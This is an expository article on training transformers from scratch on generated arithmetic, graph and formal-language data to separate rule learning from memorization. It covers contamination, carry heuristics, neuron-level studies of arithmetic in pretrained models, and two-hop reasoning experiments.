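# Training transformers from scratch on controlled data to separate rule learning from memorization

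## Why researchers train small models on data they generate

Researchers train small models on generated data to find out what language models learn. They write a program that produces examples of a task, such as adding two numbers, train a model only on some of those examples, and test it on the rest. Because they know everything the model has seen, they can investigate whether it gets a new case right by using the rule behind the task, a partial trick that happens to work, or a table of answers. This is hard to settle for a commercial system.

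The models are transformers, the type of neural network behind almost all current language models. A neural network is a large calculation with adjustable numbers called weights. A program called a tokenizer first splits the text into tokens, which may be words, pieces of words, single digits or a plus sign. The transformer turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers) and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. In each layer, an operation called attention mixes some information from other positions into each position, and a second operation transforms the result. In most of these models, attention uses only earlier positions. After the last layer, the model predicts what comes next by giving a probability for every token in the vocabulary.

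Training corrects these predictions. In the sequence 5+5=10, with one token per digit, the correct token after 5+5=1 is 0. If the model gave that token probability p, its penalty (the loss) is −log p, which is close to zero when p is close to 1 and grows without limit as p falls towards 0. An algorithm calculates a small change to each weight that would lower the loss, makes these changes, and moves on to the next batch of examples. Nothing in this procedure refers to addition, so a model can reach a low loss on the training examples either by adding or by storing the sums.

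A pretrained language model was trained on a very large body of text, much of it from the web, and outsiders usually do not know exactly which text. Training from scratch means starting from random weights, so the model has seen only the experimenter's data. Models trained this way tend to be small. *Nothing from Something* (Zeng, Griffiths and Lake, 2026), which studies whether a model can work out how zero behaves, used one transformer with about 800,000 weights and another with 124 million. Large pretrained models have many billions.

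### What a correct answer leaves open

When a pretrained model outputs 432 for 24 times 18, it may have multiplied the numbers or recalled the product from a table on a web page. It may also have used a partial procedure, such as getting the last digit from 4 times 8 and the rough size from 20 times 20; researchers have found such procedures inside pretrained models. The answer is the same in each case, so it doesn't show which method the model used. Kassner, Krojer and Schütze (2020) faced the same ambiguity with facts in *Are Pretrained Language Models Symbolic Reasoners Over Knowledge?* A model that completes a statement correctly may have inferred it or seen it in training, so they trained their own model from scratch to tell which.

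Training data often contains test items or close variants of them, a problem researchers call contamination. In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a pretrained model specialised in mathematics, the first 60% of each problem in a standard set called MATH-500. The model wrote out the rest word for word for 54.6% of the problems. On a newer set, released after the model, it did so for none. Contamination also affects programming tests. OpenAI said in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) that it had stopped reporting scores on that benchmark, a set of 500 repair tasks from public software projects. Every frontier model it tested could reproduce the reference repair or the exact wording of the problem for at least some tasks.

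Nobody outside the company can check the training data of most commercial models for test questions. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 developers on what they disclose and found that none adequately reports how much its training data overlap with its tests.

Even very large open datasets can be searched for exact strings. *Infini-gram mini* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) made 46 terabytes of web text searchable in 50 days on a single machine, and estimated that the full Common Crawl, the web archive from which most training sets derive, would take 1,200 machine-days. But an exact-string search would miss the same problem worded differently.

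Reworded test items in training data seem to matter a good deal. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) searched part of the open training data of a model called Olmo 3 for passages that pose the same task as a test item in different words. They found at least one for every problem in MBPP, a set of short Python exercises. No single standard filter removed more than 6.5% of the confirmed duplicates. They then trained Olmo 3 further on reworded versions of half the problems in MuSR, a reasoning benchmark. Accuracy rose by about 20 points on both that half and the half without duplicates. It stayed flat on a related benchmark, but this is a weak comparison because Olmo 3 scored near chance there to begin with. The model did more than store answers, since it improved on problems it had not trained on, but it seems to have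 fallen well short of learning a general skill.

### Term frequency and arithmetic

Even without a single duplicated test item, the make-up of the training text can leave a mark on the results. Razeghi, Logan and colleagues (2022), in *Impact of Pretraining Term Frequencies on Few-Shot Reasoning*, looked for one in arithmetic. They used GPT-J-6B, a model with six billion weights, because its training text, an 800-gigabyte collection called the Pile, was public and they could count in it. They asked for products such as 23 times 18, with a first number below 100 and a second between 1 and 50, and put a few solved examples in front of the question. For each first number they computed the model's accuracy over all the second numbers, and set it beside the number's count in the Pile. Their summary measure, the performance gap, is a subtraction:

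Δ = accuracy on the most frequent 10% of numbers − accuracy on the least frequent 10%

With two solved examples in the prompt, GPT-J got 35.9% of the multiplications right overall, and the gap was 77.6 points. With four examples, the gap was 70.8 points. Accuracy on addition was much higher, at 88.2% overall, but there was still a gap of 16.8 points. In multiplication, accuracy differed by more than 20 points between the numbers 23 and 24. Even the least frequent of these numbers occurred millions of times. The exception was converting decades to years, which only requires writing a zero after the number. On that task, the gap vanished once the prompt held eight examples.

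Razeghi and colleagues reasoned that a model that has learned to multiply should do about as well on 23 as on 24. That seems right, but GPT-J got barely a third of its answers correct, so there was already little reason to credit it with the rule for multiplication. The evidence is weaker on what caused the accuracy gap between frequent and rare numbers. Numbers that are frequent in text tend to be small or round, and multiplying by 10 takes less work than multiplying by 87 on almost any method, so some gap could appear even in a model that had seen every number equally often. Frequent numbers also appear in different contexts. For example, 24, unlike 23, appears in times tables as a product, so a count of "24" may partly stand in for a count of stored multiplication facts. Razeghi and colleagues did count how often the first number occurred near the correct answer, and found a still larger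 gap, 89.9 points with two examples in the prompt. The two counts probably rise and fall together, so this result does not separate their effects. The paper makes no causal claim and allows that confounders may remain.

Later work only partly answered the question. Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023), in *Pythia*, trained models of many sizes on the same text in the same order. The link between frequency and accuracy emerged only in the larger models, and the multiplication gap widened during training. But each number still appeared as often as it happened to in the Pile. Elazar, Kassner and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Causal Effects of Data Statistics on Language Model's 'Factual' Predictions*, estimated causal effects from such counts without retraining any models. This takes little compute, but the estimates depend on accounting for everything else that varies with the counts.

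The direct way to test how training data affects what a model knows is to change the data and train again. In *Rewriting History*, Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues (2025) edited the documents that seemed relevant to a fact and repeated that stretch of pretraining. The results supported some of the earlier correlations, but the documents that available methods identified as relevant did not fully explain what the model knew.

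Chan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison in Language Models*, changed how often countries were mentioned in the training data. The models had to say which of two countries is larger. In web text, larger countries get more mentions (the correlation is 0.62 on logarithmic scales), so a model that simply picks the more frequent name will often be right. The researchers trained models with 163 million weights from scratch on web text mixed with generated comparisons. Early in training, these models did pick the more frequent name, and that phase became much weaker when the researchers evened out the mentions. This is evidence that frequency causes the behavior, which counting mentions alone could not provide. Chan and colleagues point out a flaw in the experiment. To even out the mentions in natural text, they had to select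 different passages, with fewer about American politics and more about, for instance, fruit in Madagascar, so the topics changed along with the counts.

### What generated data fix, and what they cost

A program that writes all the data can change a count and leave the topics alone, because there are no topics. The experimenter settles four matters that a web corpus leaves to chance:

- How often each item appears. 23 can occur exactly as often as 24, or a hundred times less often, and the experimenter can assign frequencies at random so that they have nothing to do with difficulty.
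- The range of the inputs. If the generator never writes a number above 999, the model has never met one.
- Which cases stay out of training. These may be sums picked at random, or every sum that contains a certain digit.
- Contamination. The training set is a finite list, so a line of code can confirm that no test item is on it, and reworded copies exist only if the generator writes them.

Because researchers control the range of the data and which cases are held out, they can test a model in two ways. In-distribution test cases come from the same process as the training data, such as new three-digit sums after training on three-digit sums. Out-of-distribution cases come from a different process, such as five-digit sums. A model can improve on the first kind without improving on the second. Zeng and colleagues trained models on 10,000 short additions and subtractions in which zero never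 occurred as a term or as the whole answer, though it did occur as the last digit of answers like 10. Accuracy on new problems without zero rose and then levelled off, but accuracy on problems with zero showed no sign of improving in 50,000 training steps. Someone who saw only the in-distribution result would have thought the model could do single-digit arithmetic.

An easier but partial solution is to generate only the test data. Wu and colleagues did this to examine a strange finding that further training Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random rewards for its answers raised its score on MATH-500. On freshly generated arithmetic problems, only correct rewards brought a reliable gain. Fresh tests can therefore expose contamination, but the frequency and range of the training examples remain unknown.

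Generated data has considerable drawbacks, and researchers have measured the effect of one of them, the lack of natural language. Zeng and colleagues pretrained a model on English text from which they had removed arithmetic and mathematical symbols, keeping 45.1% of the documents. They then taught it arithmetic with a few examples of zero mixed in. It needed about half as many examples of zero as the same network without English pretraining. A model trained only on sums lacks whatever the English contributed, so it may have more difficulty with tasks that are easy for a pretrained model.

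A small model may also fail at a task that larger transformers can learn. Chan and colleagues ran their country comparison on their own small models and on OLMo-2, a family of pretrained models with open data. The OLMo-2 versions with 1 and 7 billion weights never learned to compare areas, but those with 13 and 32 billion did.

Generated datasets also tend to contain one task at a time, whereas web text mixes thousands, and the mixture affects what a model learns. Chan and colleagues found that their small models did not learn to compare countries when comparisons made up 0.01% of the training data. At 0.1%, the models learned the task, but only after a period of favouring whichever country came first, or last, in the question. At 1%, they learned it without going through that period. An experiment that trained models only on comparisons would have missed this threshold.

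Researchers who control the training data can still misread the result. Kassner and colleagues trained BERT, a transformer that fills in blanks instead of predicting the next token, on invented facts. Half the relations were symmetric, like "married to", and the rest linked things at random. The model scored 98.4% on held-out facts about the symmetric relations, which suggests that it had learned symmetry. But it also reversed the random relations nearly every time. Nothing in the training data clearly showed that this was wrong. Because Kassner and colleagues had written the data, they could find the gap, add relations that were plainly not symmetric, and train again. The model still treated about 85% of the new held-out cases as symmetric.

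### Three families of tasks

Most experiments of this kind use arithmetic, graphs or formal languages, because a short program can generate unlimited examples and grade every answer correctly.

In an arithmetic task, the model might be given 37+48= and have to produce 85. The rule is column addition with carrying, and the experimenter can vary the number of digits, the operation and the order of the digits.

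A graph is a set of points with links between them. Given the links A→B, B→C and A→D, the model has to predict whether a path leads from A to C. It does, through B. The difficulty depends on the number of points and steps. Facts can form graphs too. In an example from Kassner and colleagues, leopards are faster than sheep and sheep are faster than snails, so leopards are faster than snails. On invented two-step facts of this sort, their model scored 99.98% on the training set and 0.01% on the held-out ones, which is almost pure memorization. The model did better when they added facts that gave the entities more meaning.

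A formal language is a set of strings defined by an exact rule. One example is the set of strings of correctly paired brackets, which includes `(())()` but not `(()`. The model may have to judge whether a whole string belongs to the language, or predict which symbols can come next. After `(()`, the next symbol can be an opening or a closing bracket, but the string cannot end there. The rule holds for strings of any length, so the experimenter can train on short strings, test on long ones, and always know the right answer.

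## Stating the rule and its rivals before training

To find out how a model reaches its answers, experimenters can work out before training which questions each possible method would get right, then test the model on questions where the methods would give different answers. The order matters because it is easy to find a rule that fits results one has already seen. For example, Kassner and colleagues' model seemed to have learned which relations are symmetric, but it was reversing nearly all relations, including those that aren't symmetric.

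A lookup table is pure memorization. It returns the stored answer for every training example and does no better than guessing on anything else.

A heuristic gets many inputs right and fails on a class that the experimenter can describe in advance, regardless of which inputs were in the training data. It should therefore score close to 100% on some test sets and close to zero on others.

An ensemble of heuristics combines many partial procedures, for instance by adding up the scores they give each possible answer. If one heuristic detects that 37+48 lies between 80 and 89 and another that it ends in 5, together they give 85. The ensemble fails when the heuristics that favor the correct answer are missing, too weak or outweighed by others. The hypothesis is testable only if the experimenter lists the heuristics, because otherwise it can explain almost any pattern of errors.

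A rule gives the right answer for every input in a stated domain, including inputs outside the training range, so it should score 100% on every test set. Real models also make occasional errors, so a noisy version of the rule would sometimes fail at any step, but it would not always fail on one class of inputs.

These definitions concern only what a model outputs. The philosopher John Morrison (2024) notes in *Algorithms for Neural Networks* that doubling a number and then adding two gives the same outputs as adding one and then doubling, so no test of outputs can separate the two procedures. He proposes measuring how quickly a network learns altered versions of the task. A network that adds one and then doubles should learn 4(x+1) faster than 4x+2, while a network that has memorized its answers should have no such advantage on either. Outputs are still enough to tell a rule from a heuristic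 or a table, as long as the test includes inputs on which the two give different answers.

### A worked example: carrying in addition

Suppose a program generates sums of two n-digit numbers and draws every digit at random from 0 to 9, allowing leading zeros. Each column then has 100 equally likely pairs of digits. Of these, 45 sum to 8 or less, 10 sum to exactly 9, and 45 sum to 10 or more.

There are a million ordered pairs of three-digit numbers, so a lookup table built from 10,000 training examples covers 1% of them. The best single guess for the rest is 999, the most common sum, which is right for 0.1% of all pairs. The test should also exclude training pairs in reverse order, because a table that ignores order could answer 48+37 from 37+48.

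One simple heuristic is to add each column and ignore carries. For 268+137, it gives 395 instead of 405. It is right only if every column sums to 9 or less. Each column does so independently with probability 0.55, so the heuristic's accuracy on n-digit numbers is 0.55ⁿ. This is 16.6% for three digits and 0.25% for ten.

A better heuristic adds 1 to a column only if the two digits in the column to its right sum to 10 or more. In 268+137, the units sum to 15, so it writes 5 and adds 1 to the tens. The tens are then 6+3+1=10, and it writes 0. For the hundreds, it checks only 6+3=9, so it adds no carry and writes 3, giving 305 instead of 405. The heuristic fails whenever a column summing to 10 or more has a column summing to 9 on its left, because the carry raises the 9 to 10 and the heuristic misses the new carry this produces.

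Let a(n) be the probability that an n-digit sum contains no such pair of columns. With no columns or one column there can be no pair, so a(0) = a(1) = 1. Now add a column on the left of a sum that has n−1 columns and no error so far. The new column creates an error only if it sums to 9 (probability 0.10) and its neighbor sums to 10 or more (probability 0.45). That neighbor can't itself have completed an earlier error, since only a 9 does that, so the one remaining condition is that the other n−2 columns are free of errors. The probability of a first error at the new column is therefore 0.10 × 0.45 × a(n−2), which gives:

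a(n) = a(n−1) − 0.045 a(n−2)

So a(2) is 0.955, a(3) is 0.910 and a(10) is about 0.649. For long numbers, each extra digit multiplies the accuracy by about 0.953.

A score of 91% on three-digit sums could easily pass for the rule with a few slips. Sorting the unseen sums by their carries makes the difference clear:

| Unseen three-digit sums | Example | Share of random sums | Lookup table | Ignoring carries | Next-door carry | Rule |
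|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No carries | 312+245 | 16.6% | about 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Carries, but none through a 9 | 218+345 | 74.4% | about 0% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| A carry through a 9 | 268+137 | 9.0% | about 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| All | | 100% | about 0% | 16.6% | 91.0% | 100% |

The lookup table fails on any unseen sums. The heuristic that ignores carries fails on sums with ordinary carries, while the next-door heuristic, which checks only the neighboring column for a carry, fails only when a carry passes through a column whose digits add to 9. A noisy rule with 91% accuracy overall would still get many of those sums right.

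### Carry errors in pretrained models

Some pretrained models seem to use a heuristic similar to the next-door heuristic. Language models usually write the leading digit first, so they have to predict a carry before writing the digits that produce it. *The Lookahead Limitation* (Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann, 2025) proposes that models look only one column ahead and guess whether to carry when that column sums to 9. The next-door heuristic never carries in that case. The guessing version should also fail on about half of sums like 261+137, where the middle column sums to 9 and no carry arrives.

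Mistral-7B and Gemma-7B, which read and write numbers one digit at a time, were tested on five sets of 100 three-digit sums, grouped by their carries. Both models did well when the middle column alone settled the first digit of the answer. They struggled when the middle digits summed to 9, whether or not the ones column carried into them. This fits the hypothesis that the models guess when the middle column doesn't settle the first digit.

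Baeumel and colleagues also calculated that their heuristic should get the first digit right 97.4% of the time, and reported that the models came very close. This match is weaker evidence than it looks, because the calculation treats the 19 possible column sums, from 0 to 18, as equally likely. With random digits, 9 is the most common sum and comes up 10% of the time, so guessing in those cases should give about 95% accuracy overall. Gemma scored 97.1% with no solved example in the prompt and 98.0% with one, so it probably does somewhat better than chance when the sum is 9.

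Larger models make carry errors too, but theirs look more like slips. In *AI-rithmetic*, Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026) tested several models, including Claude Opus 4.1, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on 10,000 sums of numbers with up to 100 digits. Most errors by these three models came either from shifting one number relative to the other or from a mistake at a borderline column, where the model carried from a 9 or failed to carry from a 10 (counting any carry into the column). A model using the next-door heuristic would miss every carry that passes through a 9. Bie and colleagues instead found that the borderline errors were largely consistent with independent slips, so that a sum with m borderline columns comes out right with probability (1−p)ᵐ, where p is the chance of a slip at each one. This is closer to a noisy rule than to a fixed heuristic, although the noise is concentrated at the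 borderline columns.

### A control in which there is no rule

The lookup table is the easiest rival to isolate, because an experimenter can build a task that only a lookup table can solve. In *Arithmetic with Language Models*, Maltoni and Ferrara (2023) trained a transformer with about 701,000 weights from scratch to add two binary numbers between 0 and 127. They trained it on a random three quarters of the 16,384 possible pairs and kept the rest for testing. In fewer than 50 passes through the training data, the model got essentially all the held-out sums right.

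They then kept the same inputs but replaced every answer with a random string of eight binary digits, so the inputs carried no information about the answers and the model could only memorize. After 1,000 passes it reproduced 87.8% of the training answers, and its accuracy on held-out pairs had not improved. The network could memorize, but this took at least 20 times as long as learning to add. The model trained on real sums therefore probably didn't get its low training loss by storing them, and its held-out accuracy also rules out a pure lookup table.

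The control provides little evidence about heuristics, however. Random answers remove the rule, but they also remove every partial regularity, such as the fact that the last binary digit of a sum depends only on the last digits of the two numbers. A model that learned a large set of heuristics would also learn real addition much more easily than random strings.

In another experiment, Maltoni and Ferrara held out every addition problem in which both numbers lay between 32 and 95, instead of a random quarter of the problems, and accuracy on the held-out problems fell from 100% to 93.7%. Column-by-column addition would work equally well inside and outside that block. They concluded that the model probably turns the digits into something like a magnitude, estimates the magnitude of the sum, and turns that back into digits.

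### Heuristic neurons in pretrained models

The distinction between rules and heuristics became more pressing when researchers examined the internals of pretrained models, which seemed to rely mostly on heuristics. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied Llama3-8B, Llama3-70B, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J on problems such as 226−68, with both numbers between 0 and 300. They concluded that the models neither use a robust algorithm nor memorize.

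To find which components mattered, the researchers ran a model on one arithmetic problem, replaced a single component's output with its output on a different problem, and measured how much the probabilities of the two answers changed. In Llama3-8B, a few attention heads, which move information between positions, copied the numbers and the operator to the last position. The MLPs in the later layers, which run after attention, then produced the answer. Each MLP computes thousands of intermediate values called neurons, and about 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5%, were enough to get most problems right.

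Many of these neurons responded to simple numerical patterns. One was active for subtractions with a result between 150 and 180, and raised the probability of answers in that range. Others were active when a number was even, when the result left a certain remainder when divided by a given number, or when the two numbers were equal. Nikankin and colleagues could assign 91% of the 3,200 most important neurons for each operation to at least one type of heuristic. In 226−68, many such neurons each slightly raise the probability of 158, and together they make it the most probable answer.

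Switching neurons off supported this account. Disabling all the neurons for one heuristic lowered accuracy on the problems where it applied by an average of 29 points, from about 95%, and lowered it less on other problems. Disabling neurons from several of the heuristics that applied to a problem lowered accuracy much more than disabling the same number of other neurons. Copies of Pythia-6.9B saved throughout training showed that the heuristics built up gradually, with no sign that they had replaced a different method.

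These experiments show that the neurons matter for the problems they respond to, but they are weaker evidence that the neurons are unrelated to one another. A network that adds digit by digit would also need neurons that detect whether a result ends in 4 or lies between 200 and 299. Nikankin and colleagues used only problems in a small range, so they had no test outside it, where an ensemble and a rule should behave differently. They also caution that the results might differ for models that read numbers one digit at a time.

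Two later papers found more structure in similar models. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied how GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B add numbers from 0 to 99. They found that the models represent a number by its position on a line and on circles that repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100. On the circle for 10, the number 37 is seven tenths of the way round and 48 is eight tenths. Adding the two angles gives fifteen tenths, or one and a half turns, which is the position of 5, the last digit of 85. When they replaced GPT-J's internal state for a number with a reconstruction from the line and circles, most of that state's effect on the answer remained. But they could not isolate the step that combines the angles, and they acknowledge that a model may use other methods at the same time. GPT-J also got only 80.5% of these sums right.

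Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues (2025), in *Modular Arithmetic*, found largely separate groups of neurons for units, tens and hundreds in Llama 3 and OLMo 2 models. They ran Llama 3 8B on 347+231 and replaced the activity of its units neurons with their activity on 261+512. This changed only the last digit of the answer, from 578 to 573. Across 200 pairs of sums, such a swap produced exactly the intended answer 51% of the time for units, 33% for tens and 68.5% for hundreds. In a small follow-up, a neuron that detects results from 900 to 999 belonged to the hundreds group, and one that detects even results belonged to the units group. The heuristic neurons may therefore be parts of a digit-by-digit procedure.

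That would not yet make the procedure addition. The main experiments used only sums without carries. When Baeumel and colleagues made swaps that should have produced a carry, the target digit usually changed, but the carry usually did not appear in the next column. On their own, the digit groups therefore behave much like the heuristic that ignores carries. The models do add numbers with carries, so some other part probably handles the carries, and that part would separate a rule from a heuristic.

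*Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026) adds evidence that the heuristics are at least not tied to one way of writing a problem. It compared symbols, code and word problems in three Llama-3 models and found mostly the same types of heuristic across the three formats, though less so for division.

### When a set of heuristics amounts to a rule

If a set of heuristics gets every input right, it is hard to see what a rule would add. The carry example makes this objection exact. For three-digit sums, six checks find every carry:

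- The tens receive a carry if the units sum to 10 or more.
- The hundreds receive one if the tens sum to 10 or more, or if the tens sum to 9 and the units to 10 or more.
- The thousands receive one if the hundreds sum to 10 or more, if the hundreds sum to 9 and the tens to 10 or more, or if both sum to 9 and the units to 10 or more.

Each check is only a heuristic, but together the checks are correct for all one million pairs. So no test on three-digit sums could distinguish a model that uses these checks from one that carries column by column.

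A similar argument came up over a model trained from scratch on the board game Othello. The forum post *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics* examined a transformer with 25 million weights that had learned to predict legal moves from random games. It reported many neurons that detect particular arrangements of pieces. The post's best guess was that the model uses a collection of independent heuristics and no short algorithm, though the evidence did not rule one out. A commenter replied that a standard addition circuit would look the same, because each part performs a trivial logical operation and the parts work in parallel, so no sequence of steps is visible. *(Maybe) A Bag of Heuristics is All There Is* takes a similar view of networks in general, arguing that a set of heuristics is the easiest way to give a complete and comprehensible account of what a network computes.

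One reply uses description length, the amount one has to write to specify the procedure. Three-digit sums need six carry checks and ten-digit sums need 55, but one sentence generates them all: a column receives a carry if some column to its right sums to 10 or more and every column in between sums to 9. A list of heuristics with no such sentence behind it has to grow with every new case. The commenter on the Othello post made the same distinction and suggested that heuristics with a short generating description may be an algorithm carried out in parallel. This criterion is good but hard to apply. The legal moves in Othello depend on 1,036 arrangements of pieces, all of which follow from a short rule of the game, so finding a neuron for each would not show whether the network has the rule. The neurons that Nikankin and colleagues found may likewise have a shorter description than their list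 of types suggests.

The other reply is to test outside the range, but the choice of test cases still matters. Suppose a model trained on three-digit sums learns to look at most three columns to the right for a carry, wherever it is in the number. It makes no mistakes on three-digit sums. On random ten-digit sums it is still right about 99.7% of the time, since it fails only when a carry passes through three or more consecutive columns whose digits add up to 9. A random sample of longer sums could easily miss the problem, but the model would fail every time on sums like 5995+4007, where the carry passes through three such columns.

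A failure on longer numbers can have other causes, such as how the model tracks positions, so it does not by itself show that the model relied on heuristics. A transformer also has a fixed number of layers, which limits how many sequential steps it can carry out before each prediction. Another commenter on the Othello post noted that the obvious way to work out the board takes up to 60 sequential steps, while the model has eight layers. Whether a model has learned a rule therefore depends on the domain, so the experimenter has to state before training how long the numbers may be and how many 9s a carry may have to cross.

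## Choosing which cases to hold out

After stating the domain, the experimenter has to choose which of its cases to keep out of training. This choice determines which rivals a good test score can rule out. Four kinds of held-out split are common, and success generally shows more the further down this list the split is:

- Random cases. Training still contains close neighbours of every test case, so success rules out a lookup table and little else. The next-door carry heuristic, for example, would still score well.
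- Unseen combinations of familiar parts. The experimenter removes a whole block of combinations, but each part still appears in others. Maltoni and Ferrara's held-out block of sums was a split of this kind.
- Parts never seen in combination. Training shows what a part means on its own but never combines it with anything. To succeed, the model has to apply a procedure to material on which it has never practised it.
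- Unseen operations. Here a whole operation, such as "mother of", appears only in simple questions and never in a combined one. It does have to appear somewhere, because otherwise nothing in the data would determine the answers.

### Two-hop questions

Most experiments on the harder splits use two-hop questions, such as "Who is Bob's mother's boss?" If Bob's mother is Alice and Alice's boss is Mary, the answer is Mary. Alice is the bridge, the person the question describes but does not name. The model usually has to answer without writing out the bridge first.

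*Examining Two Hop Reasoning Through Information Content Scaling* (Johnston, Sanz and Belrose, 2025) compared three procedures for answering two-hop questions such as "Who is the boss of Bob's mother?" A lookup table stores every two-hop answer separately. A model with one store of facts looks up Bob's mother, Alice, then returns to the same store for Alice's boss. A model with two stores keeps a separate copy of the facts for each step. Duplicating the facts suits a transformer because information passes through each layer only once. By the time the model has found Alice, it is past the layers that hold the facts, so it needs another copy in later layers.

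| Two-hop questions held out | Lookup table | Two stores | One store used twice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual questions whose facts both appear in other two-hop questions, in the same role | Fails | Passes | Passes |
| All questions that use a certain fact in a certain role | Fails | Fails | Passes |
| All questions that use a certain relation | Fails | Fails | Passes |

Johnston and colleagues trained transformers with 250,000 to 15 million weights on facts about invented people, and always included every fact as a simple question. They held out seven kinds of two-hop question, and the results on all seven matched the two-store procedure. The amount of information in the models also suggested two stores. Each person had 21 attributes, 17 of which were relations to other people, so a lookup table needs 17 × 21 = 357 answers per person, one store needs 21 facts, and two stores need 42.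 Two stores best fitted an earlier estimate that a transformer can hold about two bits per weight. This evidence is weaker than the held-out tests because their own models held only about 1.6 bits per weight on simple questions. When the models wrote out the bridge before answering, they seemed to store each fact only once.

### Functional equivalence and coverage

A model that never learns the general rule can still answer some new questions by swapping parts that training showed to be interchangeable. In *Characterizing Pattern Matching and Its Limits on Compositional Task Structures*, Chang, Park and colleagues (2025) worked out exactly which questions a model can answer this way.

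Take inputs of one fixed length, and let D be the set of inputs in the training data. Two fragments that fill the same positions are functionally k-equivalent if they meet two conditions:

- D contains at least k contexts in which both fragments occur while the rest of the input stays the same.
- In every such context, both fragments give the same answer.

In a graph of all possible inputs, seen or unseen, a link joins two inputs if they differ only by a swap of k-equivalent fragments. The k-coverage of D consists of all inputs that a chain of links connects to an input in D. Chang and colleagues define pattern matching as generalization by such swaps, so it cannot extend to inputs outside the k-coverage.

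For example, suppose Ann's mother, Ben's aunt, Cal's boss and Dee's tutor are the same person, who is never named in the training data. The data contain six questions about her. The table gives the answers to these six and marks the other ten as inside or outside coverage for k = 1.

| | Birthplace | Job | Hobby | Pet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann's mother | Oslo | pilot | inside | outside |
| Ben's aunt | Oslo | inside | chess | outside |
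| Cal's boss | inside | inside | chess | outside |
| Dee's tutor | outside | outside | outside | dog |

"Ann's mother" and "Ben's aunt" have the same birthplace in training, so they are interchangeable. Swapping one for the other gives the aunt's job (pilot) and the mother's hobby (chess). "Ben's aunt" and "Cal's boss" share a hobby, so swapping them gives the boss's birthplace. Finding the boss's job takes two swaps, from "Cal's boss" to "Ben's aunt" and then to "Ann's mother". "Dee's tutor" has no column in common with anyone else, so swaps can't give her other answers or the other three people's pets.

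For k = 2, none of the ten unseen questions is inside coverage, because no two descriptions share two answers. The stricter standard is useful because two descriptions can share one answer by coincidence. If Cal's boss were someone else who also played chess, the six training examples would be the same, but the swap could give the wrong birthplace.

Chang and colleagues tested how well coverage predicts accuracy. They trained transformers from scratch on three-token inputs, with tokens drawn from a set of 50. One random table mapped the first two tokens to a bridge, and another mapped the bridge and the third token to the answer. Training used only 70% of each table's entries. With 10,000 training examples, the models learned to answer unseen questions faster when more shared contexts supported the necessary swaps, and a single shared context was rarely enough. With 5,000 examples, coverage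 at k = 1 included every test question made of familiar entries, but the models needed around 20,000 examples to answer such questions reliably.

They also calculated how much random training data a learner limited to k-coverage needs to answer every question made of familiar entities. With n tokens, the amount grows roughly as n^(2.5 − 0.5/k), so the exponent lies between 2 and 2.5. In the main experiments it was 2.26, so doubling the number of tokens multiplied the data needed by almost five. The exponent barely changed between models with 68 million and 1.5 billion weights.

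Some tasks allow few swaps. In one variant, the second token affected both the bridge and the final step, so two descriptions of the same bridge were interchangeable only if they also shared that token. Models still made errors after training on 50,000 of about 61,000 possible combinations. One model reached 96% accuracy after 36,000 passes through the data, but it had formed separate internal states for the same bridge, depending on the second token.

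Outside coverage, accuracy stayed at the chance level of 1 in 50. This reveals little about the models because the tables were random. An entry missing from training could have had any value, so even a perfect reasoner would have had to guess.

### Facts never used in composition

A more informative test gives the model every fact it needs and withholds only practice in combining them. In *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*, Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024) generated 2,000 entities, each with 20 random relations to other entities, for a total of 40,000 facts. They trained the model on each fact individually, but used only 38,000 of them (95%) in two-hop training questions, leaving the other 2,000 isolated.

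The main quantity they varied was the ratio of inferred to atomic facts, meaning the number of two-hop training questions divided by the number of composed facts:

φ = two-hop training questions / composed facts

At φ = 7.2 there are 273,600 such questions, and each composed fact is the second step in 7.2 of them on average. About 19 composed facts can follow each first step, so roughly 722,000 questions are possible, and training includes 38% of them.

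An eight-layer transformer passed 99% accuracy on the training data after about 14,000 steps. Until then, it had correctly answered at most 9.2% of unseen questions about composed facts. Its accuracy on these questions became almost perfect after roughly 50 times as many steps, a late rise known as grokking. It showed no sign of success on questions that joined two isolated facts, even after two million steps.

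When the ratio φ was higher, the model succeeded on composed facts earlier in training. At φ = 18, it reached 96.7% on unseen questions before it had finished fitting the training data, although by my calculation the training data then included about 95% of all possible questions. Changing the number of entities while keeping φ fixed made little difference, so Wang and colleagues concluded that the distribution of the data matters rather than its size. But in their design, φ also determines the share of possible questions that the model sees, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the ratio from the effect of that share.

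To find out how the model answered, they swapped internal states between similar questions, much as Nikankin and colleagues did with arithmetic problems. They also translated each internal state into the tokens it most resembled. After the late rise, the lower layers looked up the first fact and stored the bridge at the position of the first relation. The upper layers then used the bridge to look up the second fact.

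This suggests an explanation for both results. At φ = 7.2, a model that memorizes must store 40,000 facts and 273,600 answers, while one that composes needs at most two copies of the 40,000 facts. Training penalized large weights, which favours the smaller solution in the long run. But training rewarded the model for storing a fact in the upper layers only if that fact served as a second step. Isolated facts never did, so the second lookup fails for them.

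Two further experiments support this. In one, the model had to compare two entities on an attribute such as age, and it succeeded even when both ages were isolated facts. It could look up both ages in parallel in the same lower layers, so it didn't need a second copy of the facts in the upper layers. In the other, Wang and colleagues gave the upper four layers the same weights as the lower four, which made every fact available in both places. Accuracy on two-hop questions with isolated facts then rose, though much more slowly than on questions with composed facts.

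Storing the facts in the right layers may not be enough for a model to combine them. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) describes an experiment that forced the first facts into earlier layers than the second, and the model still failed to combine them.

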